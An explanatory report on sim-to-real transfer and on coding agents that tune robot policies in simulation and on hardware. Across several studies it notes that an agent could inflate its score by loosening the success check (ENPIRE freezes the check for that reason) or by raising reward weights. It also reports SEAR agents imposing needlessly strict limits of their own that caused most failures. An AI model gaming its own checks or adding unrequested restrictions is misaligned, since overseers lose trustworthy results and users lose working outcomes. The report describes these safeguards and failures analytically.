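One of the two main ways engineers reduce the sim-to-real gap is system identification, which means measuring the physical robot and setting the simulator's masses, friction and motor strengths to match. Sometimes the simulator's equations are also wrong. In 2019 a team replaced the usual formula for the ANYmal robot's motors with a neural network, and the resulting policies worked on the robot without further training, even for getting up after a fall.

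Domain randomisation leaves the simulator inexact and varies it instead. At the start of each attempt, the simulator draws physical values at random, and training looks for the policy with the highest average return:

```
choose π to maximise   E_{μ ~ ρ} [ E_{τ ~ p(τ | π, μ)} [ Σ_t γ^t r_t ] ]
```

Here π is the policy, and μ is one set of physical values, such as mass, friction and delay. The engineer chooses ρ, the distribution from which the simulator draws μ. The symbol τ is one attempt, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The inner average is over attempts in one simulated world, and the outer average is over worlds.

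This formula doesn't include the real robot, so the method relies on the robot's physics being within or close to the range ρ covers. If the range is too narrow, the policy may meet conditions it can't handle, and if it is too wide, the policy becomes cautious everywhere. According to He and Xu, engineers still set these ranges largely by trial and error.

### A worked example: pushing an object

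Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm only in simulation to push an object to a chosen place. Performance on the physical arm was about as good as in simulation. He and Xu list mass, friction, damping and latency among the properties they randomised.

A program needs much more than this description:

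| The description gives | The program also needs |
|---|---|
| The task: push an object to a target from a random starting point | The starting and target areas, and how close counts as success |
| Training takes place only in simulation | The simulator, the length of its physics step, and how often the policy acts |
| Mass, friction, damping and latency vary | A range and a distribution for each, and how often to draw new values |
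| The policy adapts to unfamiliar physics | What the policy can remember, and the size of its network |
| Training maximises the return | The reward formula, the training algorithm and its settings |

If the agent has to guess one of these details, a bad guess may not show up in simulation. For example, a simulator runs fine without modeling delay.

Suppose a policy has a single rule, which is to observe the distance between the object and the target and then move the object by a fraction k of that distance. The object starts 10 cm away. The reward at each step is minus the remaining distance in centimetres, with no discount, so a perfect return is 0. The table shows the object's distance from the target after each of six moves, with and without a one-step delay. Negative distances are past the target.

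```
                          1      2      3      4      5      6     return

k = 1,    no delay        0      0      0      0      0      0       0
k = 1,    delay           0    -10    -10      0     10     10     -40
k = 0.5,  no delay        5    2.5   1.25   0.63   0.31   0.16    -9.84
k = 0.5,  delay           5      0   -2.5   -2.5  -1.25      0   -11.25
```

If an agent leaves the camera delay out of its simulation, it will find that k = 1 is perfect, because the object reaches the target in one move. On a real arm whose camera picture is one step old, the object also reaches the target in one move, but the picture still shows it 10 cm away. The arm moves it another 10 cm, overshoots, and then swings back and forth without settling.

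Now suppose the simulator chooses between no delay and a one-step delay with equal probability. The average return is −20 for k = 1 and about −10.5 for k = 0.5, so training favors the gentler rule. That rule is more robust, but it does worse than k = 1 when there is no delay. A policy with memory could avoid this tradeoff. If the picture hadn't changed after its first move, it would wait a step before moving again. Peng and colleagues report that their policies adapted even to physics that differed significantly from anything in training.

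The agent gets no warning in simulation, because leaving out the delay raises its score. Comparing the result with the paper's simulated number, the kind of check *RECLAIM* uses, could even make the faulty version look better than the original. This risk applies to legged robots. He and Xu describe a 2018 study in which randomising the physics wasn't enough to get a quadruped walking on hardware. The researchers first had to improve their motor model, then randomised only what remained uncertain.

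### DrEureka: a language model fills in the settings

Language models were already choosing some of these settings in 2024. An earlier system, Eureka, had a model write the reward as code and improve it over repeated training runs. Its rewards beat human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, according to He and Xu.

*DrEureka* (2024) extended the idea to sim-to-real transfer by having the model choose the randomisation ranges as well as write the reward. It compared the model's choices with two existing human designs and tested the resulting policies on physical robots. He and Xu summarise the outcome as matching the human designs. The system also trained a quadruped to balance and walk on a yoga ball, a task with no earlier design to copy.

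This covers two of the hardest entries in the table above, the reward formula and the ranges. But people had built the system around the model and supplied well-tested simulators, so the model didn't have to find a bug in the physics engine or decide which experiment to run next. It also started from a task rather than a paper it had to reproduce.

### Fourteen waves of quadruped experiments

A newer project gave an agent most of that extra work. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes more than 70 experiments aimed at making DHAV1, a quadruped with 12 joints, walk over rough ground at a requested speed. The agent, Claude running in the OpenCode harness, had four GPUs and Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot-learning simulator. In each of 14 waves, it read the logs, picked a likely cause of the problem, changed the code or settings, launched new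 runs and killed the ones that had hung.

The agent worked on two kinds of policy. One was a plain network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other was HIM (hybrid internal model), a method for legged walking published in 2024.

Neither did well at first. In the first wave, HIM's average reward was about 7 to 10, because penalties for bad posture and similar faults cancelled out the reward for following the speed command. The simulator's physics engine also kept freezing partway through a run. Over the next few waves, the agent changed the training schedule, the robots' starting positions, the memory buffers and the number of simulated robots. Using fewer robots delayed the freezes but did not stop them.

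In wave 6, the agent compared types of terrain. Runs with boxes and stair-like shapes froze repeatedly, while runs on a smoother mixture of bumps and slopes finished. Khandelwal and Gupta treat the boxes and stairs as the practical root cause. But their record shows that after the change only about 30–50% of experiments finished in the typical wave, which suggests the diagnosis was incomplete. Wave 11 was the first in which all experiments finished. The fix also made the task easier, since the robot no longer had to handle boxes or stairs.

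Next, the agent read the public code of another quadruped project and ported four reward terms that its own set-up lacked:

- a reward for moving diagonally opposite legs together
- a penalty for uneven time in the air between steps
- a term that encourages the legs to move symmetrically
- a term that covers foot contact when the robot has no command to move

The agent made some of the penalties too strong, and the policies collapsed. In one run, every attempt ended with the robot's body hitting the ground. Milder penalties and a stronger reward for following commands worked much better, and the agent then spent six waves tuning the weights. The table shows one notable run from each wave. Velocity error is the gap between the requested and actual speed.

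| Wave | Main change | Total reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Milder penalties, stronger gait reward | 116.3 | 0.29 |
| 9 | More weight on following the command | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| 10 | Gait reward halved | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| 11 | Stronger penalties for height and tilt | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| 12 | Stronger penalty for uneven air time | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| 13 | Still more weight on following the command | 174.1 | 0.282 |
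| 14 | Gait reward halved again | 151.1 | 0.272 |

The run with the highest reward had one of the largest errors. Raising a reward weight can increase the total reward even if the robot walks no better, so rewards from runs with different weights aren't comparable. An autoresearch loop that kept any change that raised the reward would have kept the wave 13 setting. A person or the agent has to choose a measure that the agent's own edits can't inflate.

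The best run reached a velocity error of 0.263, and 97% of its attempts lasted the full time without a fall. Khandelwal and Gupta say the agent reproduced this result five times but name only three runs. Those runs agree to three decimal places, which suggests that they used the same random seed. If so, they show that the computation is repeatable, but not that training with a different seed would do as well. The improvements after wave 9 are small enough that some could be due to chance.

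On rough terrain, HIM stayed at an average terrain level of 0.0, while the PPO policy reached 5.87 with the same terrain and reward settings. HIM's robots survived by standing still. The agent moved most of its effort to PPO and kept HIM for comparison, which made sense if the goal was to get a robot walking.

HIM was the important part for judging whether agents can rebuild a paper, but its result is hard to interpret. Khandelwal and Gupta report no run that compares their port with a number from the HIM paper, so the failure could come from the port, the settings or the method's fit with this robot. They say the failure is evidence about one port, not about HIM in general. Running the port on the original robot and terrain first would have separated these explanations.

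The person in the project gave short, broad instructions, such as tuning both kinds of policy or consulting public implementations for the terrain settings, and usually chose the topic of the next phase. The agent chose the experiments and did the coding, monitoring and debugging. But the person's suggestion to consult public code mattered a great deal, because both the smoother terrain and the four reward terms drew on that code. The project did not compare this arrangement with a human researcher working alone.

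The project ran entirely in simulation and reports no test on a physical DHAV1 or in a second simulator. It therefore covers the training stage of the sim-to-real method but does not test transfer.

### Motion tracking with hidden physics

A second simulator can stand in for the real robot. *RLE-BENCH* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this in five of its 51 robot-engineering tasks. The agent must train a policy that makes a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, copy a 20-second recording of human movement. The recordings show dancing, fighting, running, sprinting, and falling and getting up. The policy sets targets for 29 joints, 50 times a second.

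The agent gets one GPU for four hours, a working training environment and a reference version of PPO that it may use or ignore. It never sees the test. The grader runs the policy in a different version of the MuJoCo simulator with a finer time step, and varies the dynamics, sensors, terrain and delay. It also pushes the robot. The score for each hidden test is:

```
score = 0.7*T + 0.3*U - 0.15*min(J / J_max, 1) - 0.05*F
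```

T measures how closely the body follows the recording, U is the share of time the robot survives, J is how jerky its actions are, and F is 1 if it falls. A policy that stayed up but ignored the recording could score at most 0.3. The final score is the average over eight hidden tests, shown in the table multiplied by 100.

| Model | Score | Average joint position error | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
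| GPT-6 Astra | 78.9 | 33 mm | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.6 | 40 mm | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.8 | 35 mm | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 68.0 | 44 mm | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.0 | 52 mm | 87% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 58.0 | 56 mm | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.6 | 70 mm | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 28.9 | 62 mm | 46% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.5 | 62 mm | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.1 | 79 mm | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.2 | 89 mm | 27% |

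The three best models have almost the same score, and their robots rarely fall. Progress has been fast. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored more than twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8, from May. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also did well for its price. Its runs cost $0.40 on average across the whole benchmark, compared with $39 for GPT-6 Astra.

These scores are good evidence that an agent can do the engineering a sim-to-real method requires, but weaker evidence that it can implement a particular method. The agent starts from a task description and can earn the points with any policy that works, whether or not it follows a published method. The scores also come from one selected run per recording, and Ma, Gao and colleagues describe the scoring thresholds as provisional for every recording except the dance.

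The motion-tracking scores alone can't show how much the hidden changes lowered performance. The benchmark's tasks for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, give some idea. Agents could test these models during development, and in the ordinary versions the final score was within 5 points of the development score. In the robustness versions, where the grader added disturbances that the agent had never seen, the final score was 19 points lower on one set of tasks and 41 points lower on the other. Several agents invented disturbances to train against, but none eliminated the drop. Domain randomisation poses the same problem, since an engineer has to choose the range of conditions without knowing exactly what the robot will face.

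### Training a policy or writing a controller

For some agents, reinforcement learning isn't the best way to control a robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues), which Anthropic published in July 2026, compared several approaches. On simple problems, such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller in Python.

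Berman and colleagues attribute this to how much preparation training needs. The model has to define the simulated environment and the reward, make several interdependent choices, and wait longer to see whether they worked. The exception was TwinFlipper, a new game in which two flippers keep a ball in the air. Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy for this game, although it was relatively weak with the other approaches.

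The tests also covered two simulated Unitree robots, the four-legged Go2 and the G1 humanoid. The models had four hours and a GPU, and could change the reward, the environment and the network. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies, but no model got the G1 to stand up from the floor. Claude Opus 4.6 never got the Go2 up when its starting positions included lying on its back.

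Two months later, agents in RLE-Bench were training the same humanoid to fall and get up again. Newer models account for some of the difference, but the tasks also differ. RLE-Bench supplies a recording of the movement, so the policy has a target to copy at every moment. An agent given only the instruction to stand up must work out what to reward along the way. A paper that publishes its reference motions and reward terms would give an agent similar help.

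### When the agent chooses the approach

Agents seldom train a policy unless something prompts them to. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,156 simulated tasks for 47 robots, from opening jars to playing badminton. An agent may control the robot directly, write a program to control it, or train a policy. Agents trained a policy in only six of the 1,489 attempts that another agent classified. Most tasks supplied no training library, and many can be done without a trained policy.

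The set-up can affect how well agents do. In one soccer task, each team has two humanoid robots, and the agent has to control every joint. One version provides a GPU, a reinforcement-learning library, copies of the match for training and an example of how to train a walking policy. The other provides only CPUs. In the settings where agents rely on the robot's own sensors, they trained a policy in 17 of 20 attempts with the GPU and won four, all with trained policies. They won none of the 20 attempts without it. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with the GPU and lost 3–13 without it.

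The comparison can't separate the effects of the GPU, the library and the worked example. But it shows that the resources an agent is given can determine whether it uses reinforcement learning at all, so an agent's failure to rebuild a robotics paper may reflect missing resources rather than a lack of skill.

The exam also has a suite, RoboEngineer, that imitates the whole sim-to-real loop. The agent tunes a controller in one simulator, deploys it to another whose physics differs in undisclosed ways, and then improves it using feedback from the deployment. The 30 tasks cover drones, a racing car, a humanoid and quadrupeds. As in the rest of the exam, the agent starts from a task description, not a paper.

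Across all the suites, Wang and colleagues tested eight agents on 456 hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% when it had only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, a single attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25% and Gemini 4 Argon 24%. The researchers had removed tasks they judged easy or that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, could solve, so these rates would be higher on a typical selection of tasks.

GPT-6 Astra did far better with full access to the simulator. On the 391 tasks that allow both conditions, it solved 77% with full access and 30% without. To find out why, the researchers gave the agent parts of that access separately:

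| What GPT-6 Astra could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact position of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
| All of these | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

The 28% comes from a slightly different set of tests from the 30%, because some of these tasks keep running while the agent thinks.

Resets helped more than exact positions did. When the agent had unlimited resets, 66% of its successes came in attempts that started from a saved state, which let it practise a difficult step without repeating the earlier ones. Only 14% came on the first attempt. A physical robot has no saved states, and after a failed attempt someone may have to put the objects back by hand.

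## What happens when the agent's work reaches a physical robot?

Coding agents can now improve a physical robot's behaviour in hours, sometimes with only minutes of robot time. In the studies that show this, people first set up the robot, the tools and often the means of judging success. No agent in these studies started from a single published method and implemented it faithfully on hardware, so the studies show more about how agents do robot engineering than about how they implement papers.

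### ENPIRE: practising on the robot

When an autoresearch loop runs in simulation, the simulator resets the environment and scores each attempt. On a physical robot, people usually do both and keep the arm from breaking things. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a project from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley released in June, agents automated this work with human help before the research began.

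The preparation produces three pieces of software for each task:

- Safety limits keep the arms inside a fixed region. Leaving the region ends the attempt as a failure.
- A success check decides whether an attempt worked. People record a few minutes of successes and failures and say how accurate and fast the check must be, and the agent writes a program that tells them apart. For putting a pin in a hole, the agent combined camera images, the depth of the pin and the force on the arm.
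- A reset routine returns the scene to a starting state. For seating a graphics card in a motherboard, the routine finds the card, pulls it out with a controlled grip and carries it back. It often restarts the task just before the hardest step, which saves robot time.

People assess these programs, and the agent refines them. The programs are then frozen, and the agent can call them but not edit them, because it could otherwise raise its score by loosening the success check.

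The agent then works without people, under instructions to reach a 100% success rate over 50 consecutive attempts. It reads papers, picks an approach, edits the training code, runs the robot, studies the logs and videos, and keeps the changes that help. Some agents wrote controllers by hand. Others used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy demonstrations, or reinforcement learning, or a mixture. The agents started with robots that the researchers had already connected to PLD, a reinforcement-learning pipeline that some of the researchers had published in 2025.

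On the pin task, a team of agents worked through more than 80 ideas in about three hours, and only a few made much difference. The best one, which kept the policy close to the demonstrations while reinforcement learning improved it, added 10.8 percentage points to the team's average success rate. Tuning the batch size added 0.9 points. NVIDIA's project page, *ENPIRE*, also labels a rise of 12.5 points "Re-evaluate". This suggests that retesting a policy moved the score more than any new idea did, so some of the apparent progress may be measurement noise.

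### What the 99% means

Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on physical tasks that include inserting pins, cutting a zip tie and Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. An attempt counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy could reach 99% with a much lower success rate p on each one:

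```
1 - (1 - p)^8 = 0.99    gives    p = 0.44
```

The 44% figure is only an illustration, because the policy sees each failure before it tries again, so the tries aren't independent. Xiao and colleagues argue that the ability to recover matters as much as precision on the first try. That is reasonable for a robot that can try again, but a production line with time for only one try depends on the first-try success rate.

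Push-T was also much harder on a physical robot than in simulation. Xiao and colleagues asked Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6 for hand-written controllers. All three agents solved the task in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code took about twice as long. On the real table, two of the three failed. Xiao and colleagues blame friction and robot movements that vary from one trial to the next, which makes it hard to tell whether a change to the code helped. For the later tasks, they encouraged agents to combine hand-written code with learned policies.

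### More robots, more tokens

Xiao and colleagues built eight identical stations, each with two arms, one GPU and its own agent. The agents shared their code through Git, a version-control system, and copied each other's successful ideas.

| Task | One robot | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, time to a full score | about 5 hours | about 2 hours |
| Pin insertion, time to near-perfect success | more than 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes |

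Eight robots cut the time by a little more than half but used about three times as many robot-hours. Each robot also spent more of its time idle, because the agents were reading and summarising each other's work. Token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. The total tokens needed to reach a working policy grew much faster than the time fell. A larger fleet makes sense if a team cares more about speed than cost.

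Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, points out that the method works only on tasks that software can reset and score. A task such as folding laundry into a drawer may be harder to reset than to do.

### When agents set up their own practice

An agent that writes its own reset routine also chooses the situations it practises on. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Luma AI, tested whether success in practice carries over to new scenes. Agents had up to 12 hours with a two-armed robot on each of five tasks, and had to learn to reset the scene themselves. On four of the tasks, practice ended early after ten successes in a row. An operator then set up ten new scenes for each task and ran the finished program once on each scene.

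Six practice runs reached ten successes in a row. Only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten of the operator's scenes, and two succeeded in four. In Push-T, only 10 of Claude Opus 5's 64 practice starts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. Overall, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 70.2%, GPT-6 Astra's 41.4% and Opus 5's 35.6%.

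The agents also set themselves rules that were too strict. Wang and colleagues examined all 116 failures and partial successes and found that no scene was physically impossible. In 87 of them, the program stopped at a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen, typically after one mishap during practice. Fable 5.1, for example, decided that the arm couldn't reach beyond 0.49 metres, but tilting the gripper would have extended its reach to 0.56 metres. An engineer who read the program could have questioned that limit.

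ENPIRE's success rates depend on reset routines that agents also wrote, although people assessed those routines first. The success rates may be lower in scenes that someone else arranges.

### SimEX: practising in simulation first

In September 2026, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, mostly from Amazon's robotics group and the University of Texas, took a different approach in *SimEX*. Their agent does nearly all of its practice in a simulator and gets only five trials on the robot. The agent builds a toolbox instead of training a neural network. The toolbox consists of a Python file of perception and movement functions and a written guide to using them. For each new task, a language model reads both and writes a short program that controls the robot.

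The agent first builds a rough simulator of the workspace from a photograph, a description of the objects and a library of 3D models. It then invents practice tasks by varying the objects or their weight, friction or position, and writes a test for each task. When it finds a weakness, it improves the toolbox until the simulated robot succeeds, then reruns some older tasks to check that nothing has broken. Four copies of this process run in parallel. They can read about each other's ideas but not copy each other's code, which keeps them from all getting stuck on the same approach.

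On the robot, each of the five trials goes through the same steps:

1. The language model writes a program from the current toolbox, and the robot runs it once.
2. The simulator replays the same program. If the simulated robot behaves differently in a way that matters, the agent corrects the simulator.
3. The agent proposes several explanations for what went wrong and builds a repaired toolbox for each, usually four.
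4. It tests the repairs in the corrected simulator, both on the failed attempt and on new test scenes.
5. It decides how far to trust those tests, and picks a repair for the next trial or keeps the old toolbox.

If a gripper closes beside a plate instead of on it, the camera's position could be slightly wrong, or the plate could have slid. With a simulator, the agent can check which explanation reproduces the miss instead of running a physical trial for each.

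The five trials took about ten minutes of robot time per task. Hu and colleagues then ran each method ten times on each of three tasks, which were putting four plates in a tote (an open box), folding a towel in half, and scanning the barcodes of two objects before putting them away:

| Method | Plates | Towel | Barcodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimEX | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 of 30 |
| ENPIRE, reimplemented | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 30 |
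| ASPIRE, reimplemented | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 30 |
| Simulation only, no robot trials | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 30 |
| Program written directly, no practice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |

ASPIRE, another 2026 system, builds a library of written skills in simulation and uses it to make repairs on the robot. The simulation-only method follows DrEureka's principle but writes code instead of training a policy.

Hu and colleagues also compared four language models on seven barcode tasks, with a second simulator in place of the robot. SimEX succeeded in 85% of trials with Fable 5.1, 82% with GPT-6 Astra, 77% with Opus 5 and 67% with GPT-5.5. The best outside method succeeded in 6% to 18%, depending on the model. SimEX's lead therefore doesn't depend on one model, at least in simulation, but they tested only Fable 5.1 on the physical robot.

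### How fair was the comparison?

The gap between 26 and 3 successes is too wide to be chance, but it doesn't show that SimEX is better than ENPIRE. Hu and colleagues reimplemented the rival methods in their own set-up and gave every method that learns on the robot the same five trials. ENPIRE's agents normally have from 40 minutes to several hours, on up to eight robots, with a reset routine and a success check built for the task. They can also train neural networks, while the reimplemented version only edits code. Five trials give a method that learns by trial and error very little data. The reimplemented version used a stronger model, Fable 5.1 instead of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, but that didn't make up for the difference.

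I see no sign that the researchers weakened the competing methods on purpose. Guanya Shi, one of SimEX's two team leads, also helped lead ENPIRE and co-wrote ASPIRE. Hu and colleagues mark the reimplemented methods with an asterisk and say what they changed. The equal budget suits their question of how to make the most of very few physical trials. A team with many robots and a free week has a different question, and nobody has compared SimEX with ENPIRE when ENPIRE has its usual resources.

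Comparing SimEX with versions that lack one part is a fairer test, because everything else stays the same. On the simulated barcode tasks with Fable 5.1, the full system succeeded in 85% of trials. When the agent kept its toolbox but made repairs directly from the robot's failures, without consulting the simulator, it succeeded in 58%. When it practised only on a fixed target instead of inventing its own tasks, it succeeded in 24%. So the broad practice made the biggest difference, and the simulator made each robot trial more useful.

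A person reset the scene between trials, a step ENPIRE had automated. The study also used one type of robot and one physical task from each family, and Hu and colleagues name the single robot platform as a limitation.

A quite different project gives better evidence that the idea carries over. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues at MIT (2026) asked agents to design small robots from brick-compatible parts, motors and 3D-printed pieces, and program them to cross obstacles. People then built the designs. None of the first 15 that passed in simulation crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears disengaged.

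Claude Opus 5.5 then corrected the simulator by asking for measurements of the parts and adjusting the physics to match videos of real runs. One measurement showed that a friction pin holds 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the assumed 24.5. With the corrected simulator, 73% of the designs that passed at the two easier levels also crossed the real course within three tries. After the agents watched videos of the failures and redesigned the robots once, the figure rose to 93%.

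### Should the model stay in control?

SimEX's language model writes a program, which the robot then runs without further input from the model. Hu and colleagues tested the alternative, in which the model looks at the scene and chooses each movement during the task. None of the 15 attempts at three barcode tasks finished in the time allowed. In each attempt, the robot spent about 40 minutes waiting for roughly 30 model responses, over 50 times longer than it spent moving.

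Others have had much better results. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that an agent controlling a physical robot live succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups. In *SEAR*, GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% when it controlled the robot live and 41.4% when it wrote a program beforehand. Fable 5.1 scored about the same either way, because even in live control it wrote scripts for nearly every command.

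The set-ups differ enough to explain most of the disagreement. SimEX's test was timed, and the model had to issue each low-level movement. Jia and colleagues' agent could also write programs as it worked. Live control seems to help some models notice and correct their mistakes, but in *SEAR* a live attempt took a median of 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for a finished program. An engineer rebuilding a published controller that acts 30 or 50 times a second can't put a model in the control loop.

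### Project Fetch: a robot dog and a beach ball

The studies so far compare agents with other agents. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) also timed people. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its employees, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, where online information was plentiful but partly wrong. The other team got stuck there until the organisers gave them a hint. But the team without Claude was quicker to write a control program and to track the robot's position, while the Claude team wrote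 about nine times as much code and tried several ideas at once.

People also made mistakes that an agent could easily make. The Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, with the other team's table less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off.

At the time, the company's best model, Claude Opus 4.1, couldn't do the tasks alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, the second phase, repeated most of them in June with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved the commands and approved each move to the next task. The model's times are averages of three runs:

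| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 min 35 s |
| All five tasks timed in phase two | Not all finished | 264 minutes | 12 min 7 s |

The five tasks included connecting to the camera and the lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) and detecting the ball. Opus 4.7 did them with 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth of what the Claude team had written.

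The agent failed at the last step, bringing the ball back autonomously. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. The robot has to see where the ball has rolled, work out how the last push went wrong and adjust the next one. No human team had managed to program this step either, though people could do it by hand with a controller. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do it with more time and support.

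The speed-up is large enough to be credible despite the small samples, but the tasks suit a language model. Most involve finding the right software library and connecting things, and the manufacturer's software already made the robot walk. Ilie and colleagues note that no task required developing a low-level control policy, which is what most sim-to-real papers are about.

### What people supplied

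Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, recommend recording human involvement separately from the strength of the evidence, so that a study with a lot of help isn't mistaken for a weak one, or an autonomous simulation for a strong one. People's contributions to these studies were considerable:

- *ENPIRE*: the robots, ready-made tools for vision and motion planning, demonstrations, recordings of success and failure, requirements for the success check, feedback on the reset routines, and a working reinforcement-learning pipeline.
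- *SimEX*: a calibrated robot and its basic controls, the photograph and description of the workspace, the library of 3D models, the task descriptions, and a reset after every trial.
- *Project Fetch*, phase two: a robot that could already walk, the order of the tasks, the connection to the laptop, and approval of every command.
- *SEAR*: the robot, the vision and control tools, and the test scenes. An operator also confirmed the results.
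- *RoboBuilder*: the parts, the obstacle courses and the measurements that the agent asked for. People also built 135 robots by hand, which took an estimated 240 hours including repairs and tests.

The agents did most of the programming and much of the diagnosis. People mostly chose the goals, did the physical work and decided what counted as success. In ENPIRE, though, the agents also wrote the success check, based on people's requirements.

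### Did any study start from one paper?

None of these studies took one published method and reproduced its result on a physical robot without changing the method. ENPIRE's agents read papers and started from a published training pipeline, but their goal was a high success rate, and they could change anything that got in the way of it. SimEX was compared with published methods, but Hu and colleagues adapted those methods to a new interface and a much smaller budget, so the scores can't be checked against the original papers. Project Fetch had no paper to follow.

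The closest case, *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (Xie, Chen and Goldberg, 2026), was tested only in simulation. Claude Code with Fable 5 applied a method that Zhou, Hou and Mason published in 2019, which plans efficient paths for a pusher that touches an object at one fixed point. The new task was to push blocks shaped like all 26 letters, which requires changing the point of contact. The agent kept the algorithm unchanged and wrote an adapter that chooses where to touch the block, moves the pusher there and starts again when a push stops working. The method succeeded in 90.2% of 650 attempts, and in 97.2% after the agent improved the adapter.

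That is a good model for carrying a method over faithfully, because it keeps the method separate from the agent's additions, so a reader can see which of them changed. But the agent also wrote its own controller, which succeeded in 99.4% of attempts with less than half as many pushes. An agent told to maximise the success rate would have dropped the published method at that point, much as Khandelwal and Gupta's agent moved its effort from HIM to PPO. A test of faithful implementation on hardware would have to fix the method in advance, use the paper's robot and compare the result with the paper's physical trials.

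## What separates a reproduced result from a deployed product?

A method can match the result reported in its paper and still be of no use to a company. The researchers chose the dataset, the hardware and the measure of success. A product has to work on its users' data at a cost the company can afford, and someone has to fix it when it breaks. Agents can check many of these requirements, but only against a target. The paper provides that target for a reproduction, but someone at the company has to set it for a product.

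### Requirements beyond the paper's number

Suppose a company wants to add speculative decoding to its chat service, and an agent has already reproduced the threefold speed-up on the paper's translation test. The company still needs the following:

| Requirement | What an agent can check | What someone has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the users' own data | The speed-up on a sample of real conversations | Which sample represents the users, and the smallest speed-up worth having |
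| Speed and cost | Response times and GPU costs at each level of traffic | The slowest acceptable response, and the budget |
| Licences and data rights | Which licences cover the code, weights and data | Whether to accept the terms, and whether the company may train on its users' conversations |
| Integration | Whether the service still builds and runs with the new code | Which existing features the change may affect |
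| Tests | Whether they all pass | Which behaviour they have to protect |
| Security | Known flaws in the code and in the packages it uses | Which attacks the service must withstand, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Monitoring | Whether a measure, such as the share of guesses kept, has crossed a limit | The measures, the limits and who gets the alarm |
| Rollback | Whether the service can switch back to ordinary decoding, and how quickly | How bad things must get before it does |
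| Responsibility | Nothing | Who answers for a failure |

Agents can do most of the work on speed, integration and tests, because a program can measure the result. For example, EAGLE's speed-up shrank to 1.21 times as the server got busier. An agent can plot speed-up against load for the company's own traffic, but whether a 1.21-times speed-up justifies the extra memory and maintenance depends on the company's budget.

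Choosing the tests also takes judgement. Someone has to pick a statistical way to compare the new system's answers with the old ones and decide how large a difference users would tolerate. A word-for-word comparison won't work because answers vary with the batch size anyway.

Licensing can stop a project before any of these issues arise. Only about half of the code repositories in Wolter and Veeramacheneni's conference sample had a licence. An agent can avoid this problem by implementing the method from the paper without copying any code, but a patent may still cover the method, which is a question for a lawyer.

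Many companies struggle to set the targets. *On to the Next Bottleneck*, a survey by the investment firm Madrona, found that 49% of product and engineering leaders named unclear specifications as a current bottleneck. Only long code review queues came up more often, at 57%.

Nobody can delegate the responsibility in the last row of the table to an agent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites Treude's finding that the agents' terms of service consistently make the human user legally responsible for the code.

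### How many failures are too many?

Suppose a robot arm seats 1,000 graphics cards a day and gets 99% of them right. (ENPIRE's 99% counts any task completed within eight tries, so a factory with that robot would also have to allow time for retries.) The arm leaves ten failures a day for someone to handle. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failure costs. In this invented example, the robot saves 50 cents per card, or $500 a day:

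```

saving    cost of failures    net per day

a worker reseats the card, $2 each      $500      10 * $2                 $480
the motherboard breaks, $200 each       $500      10 * $200            -$1,500
```

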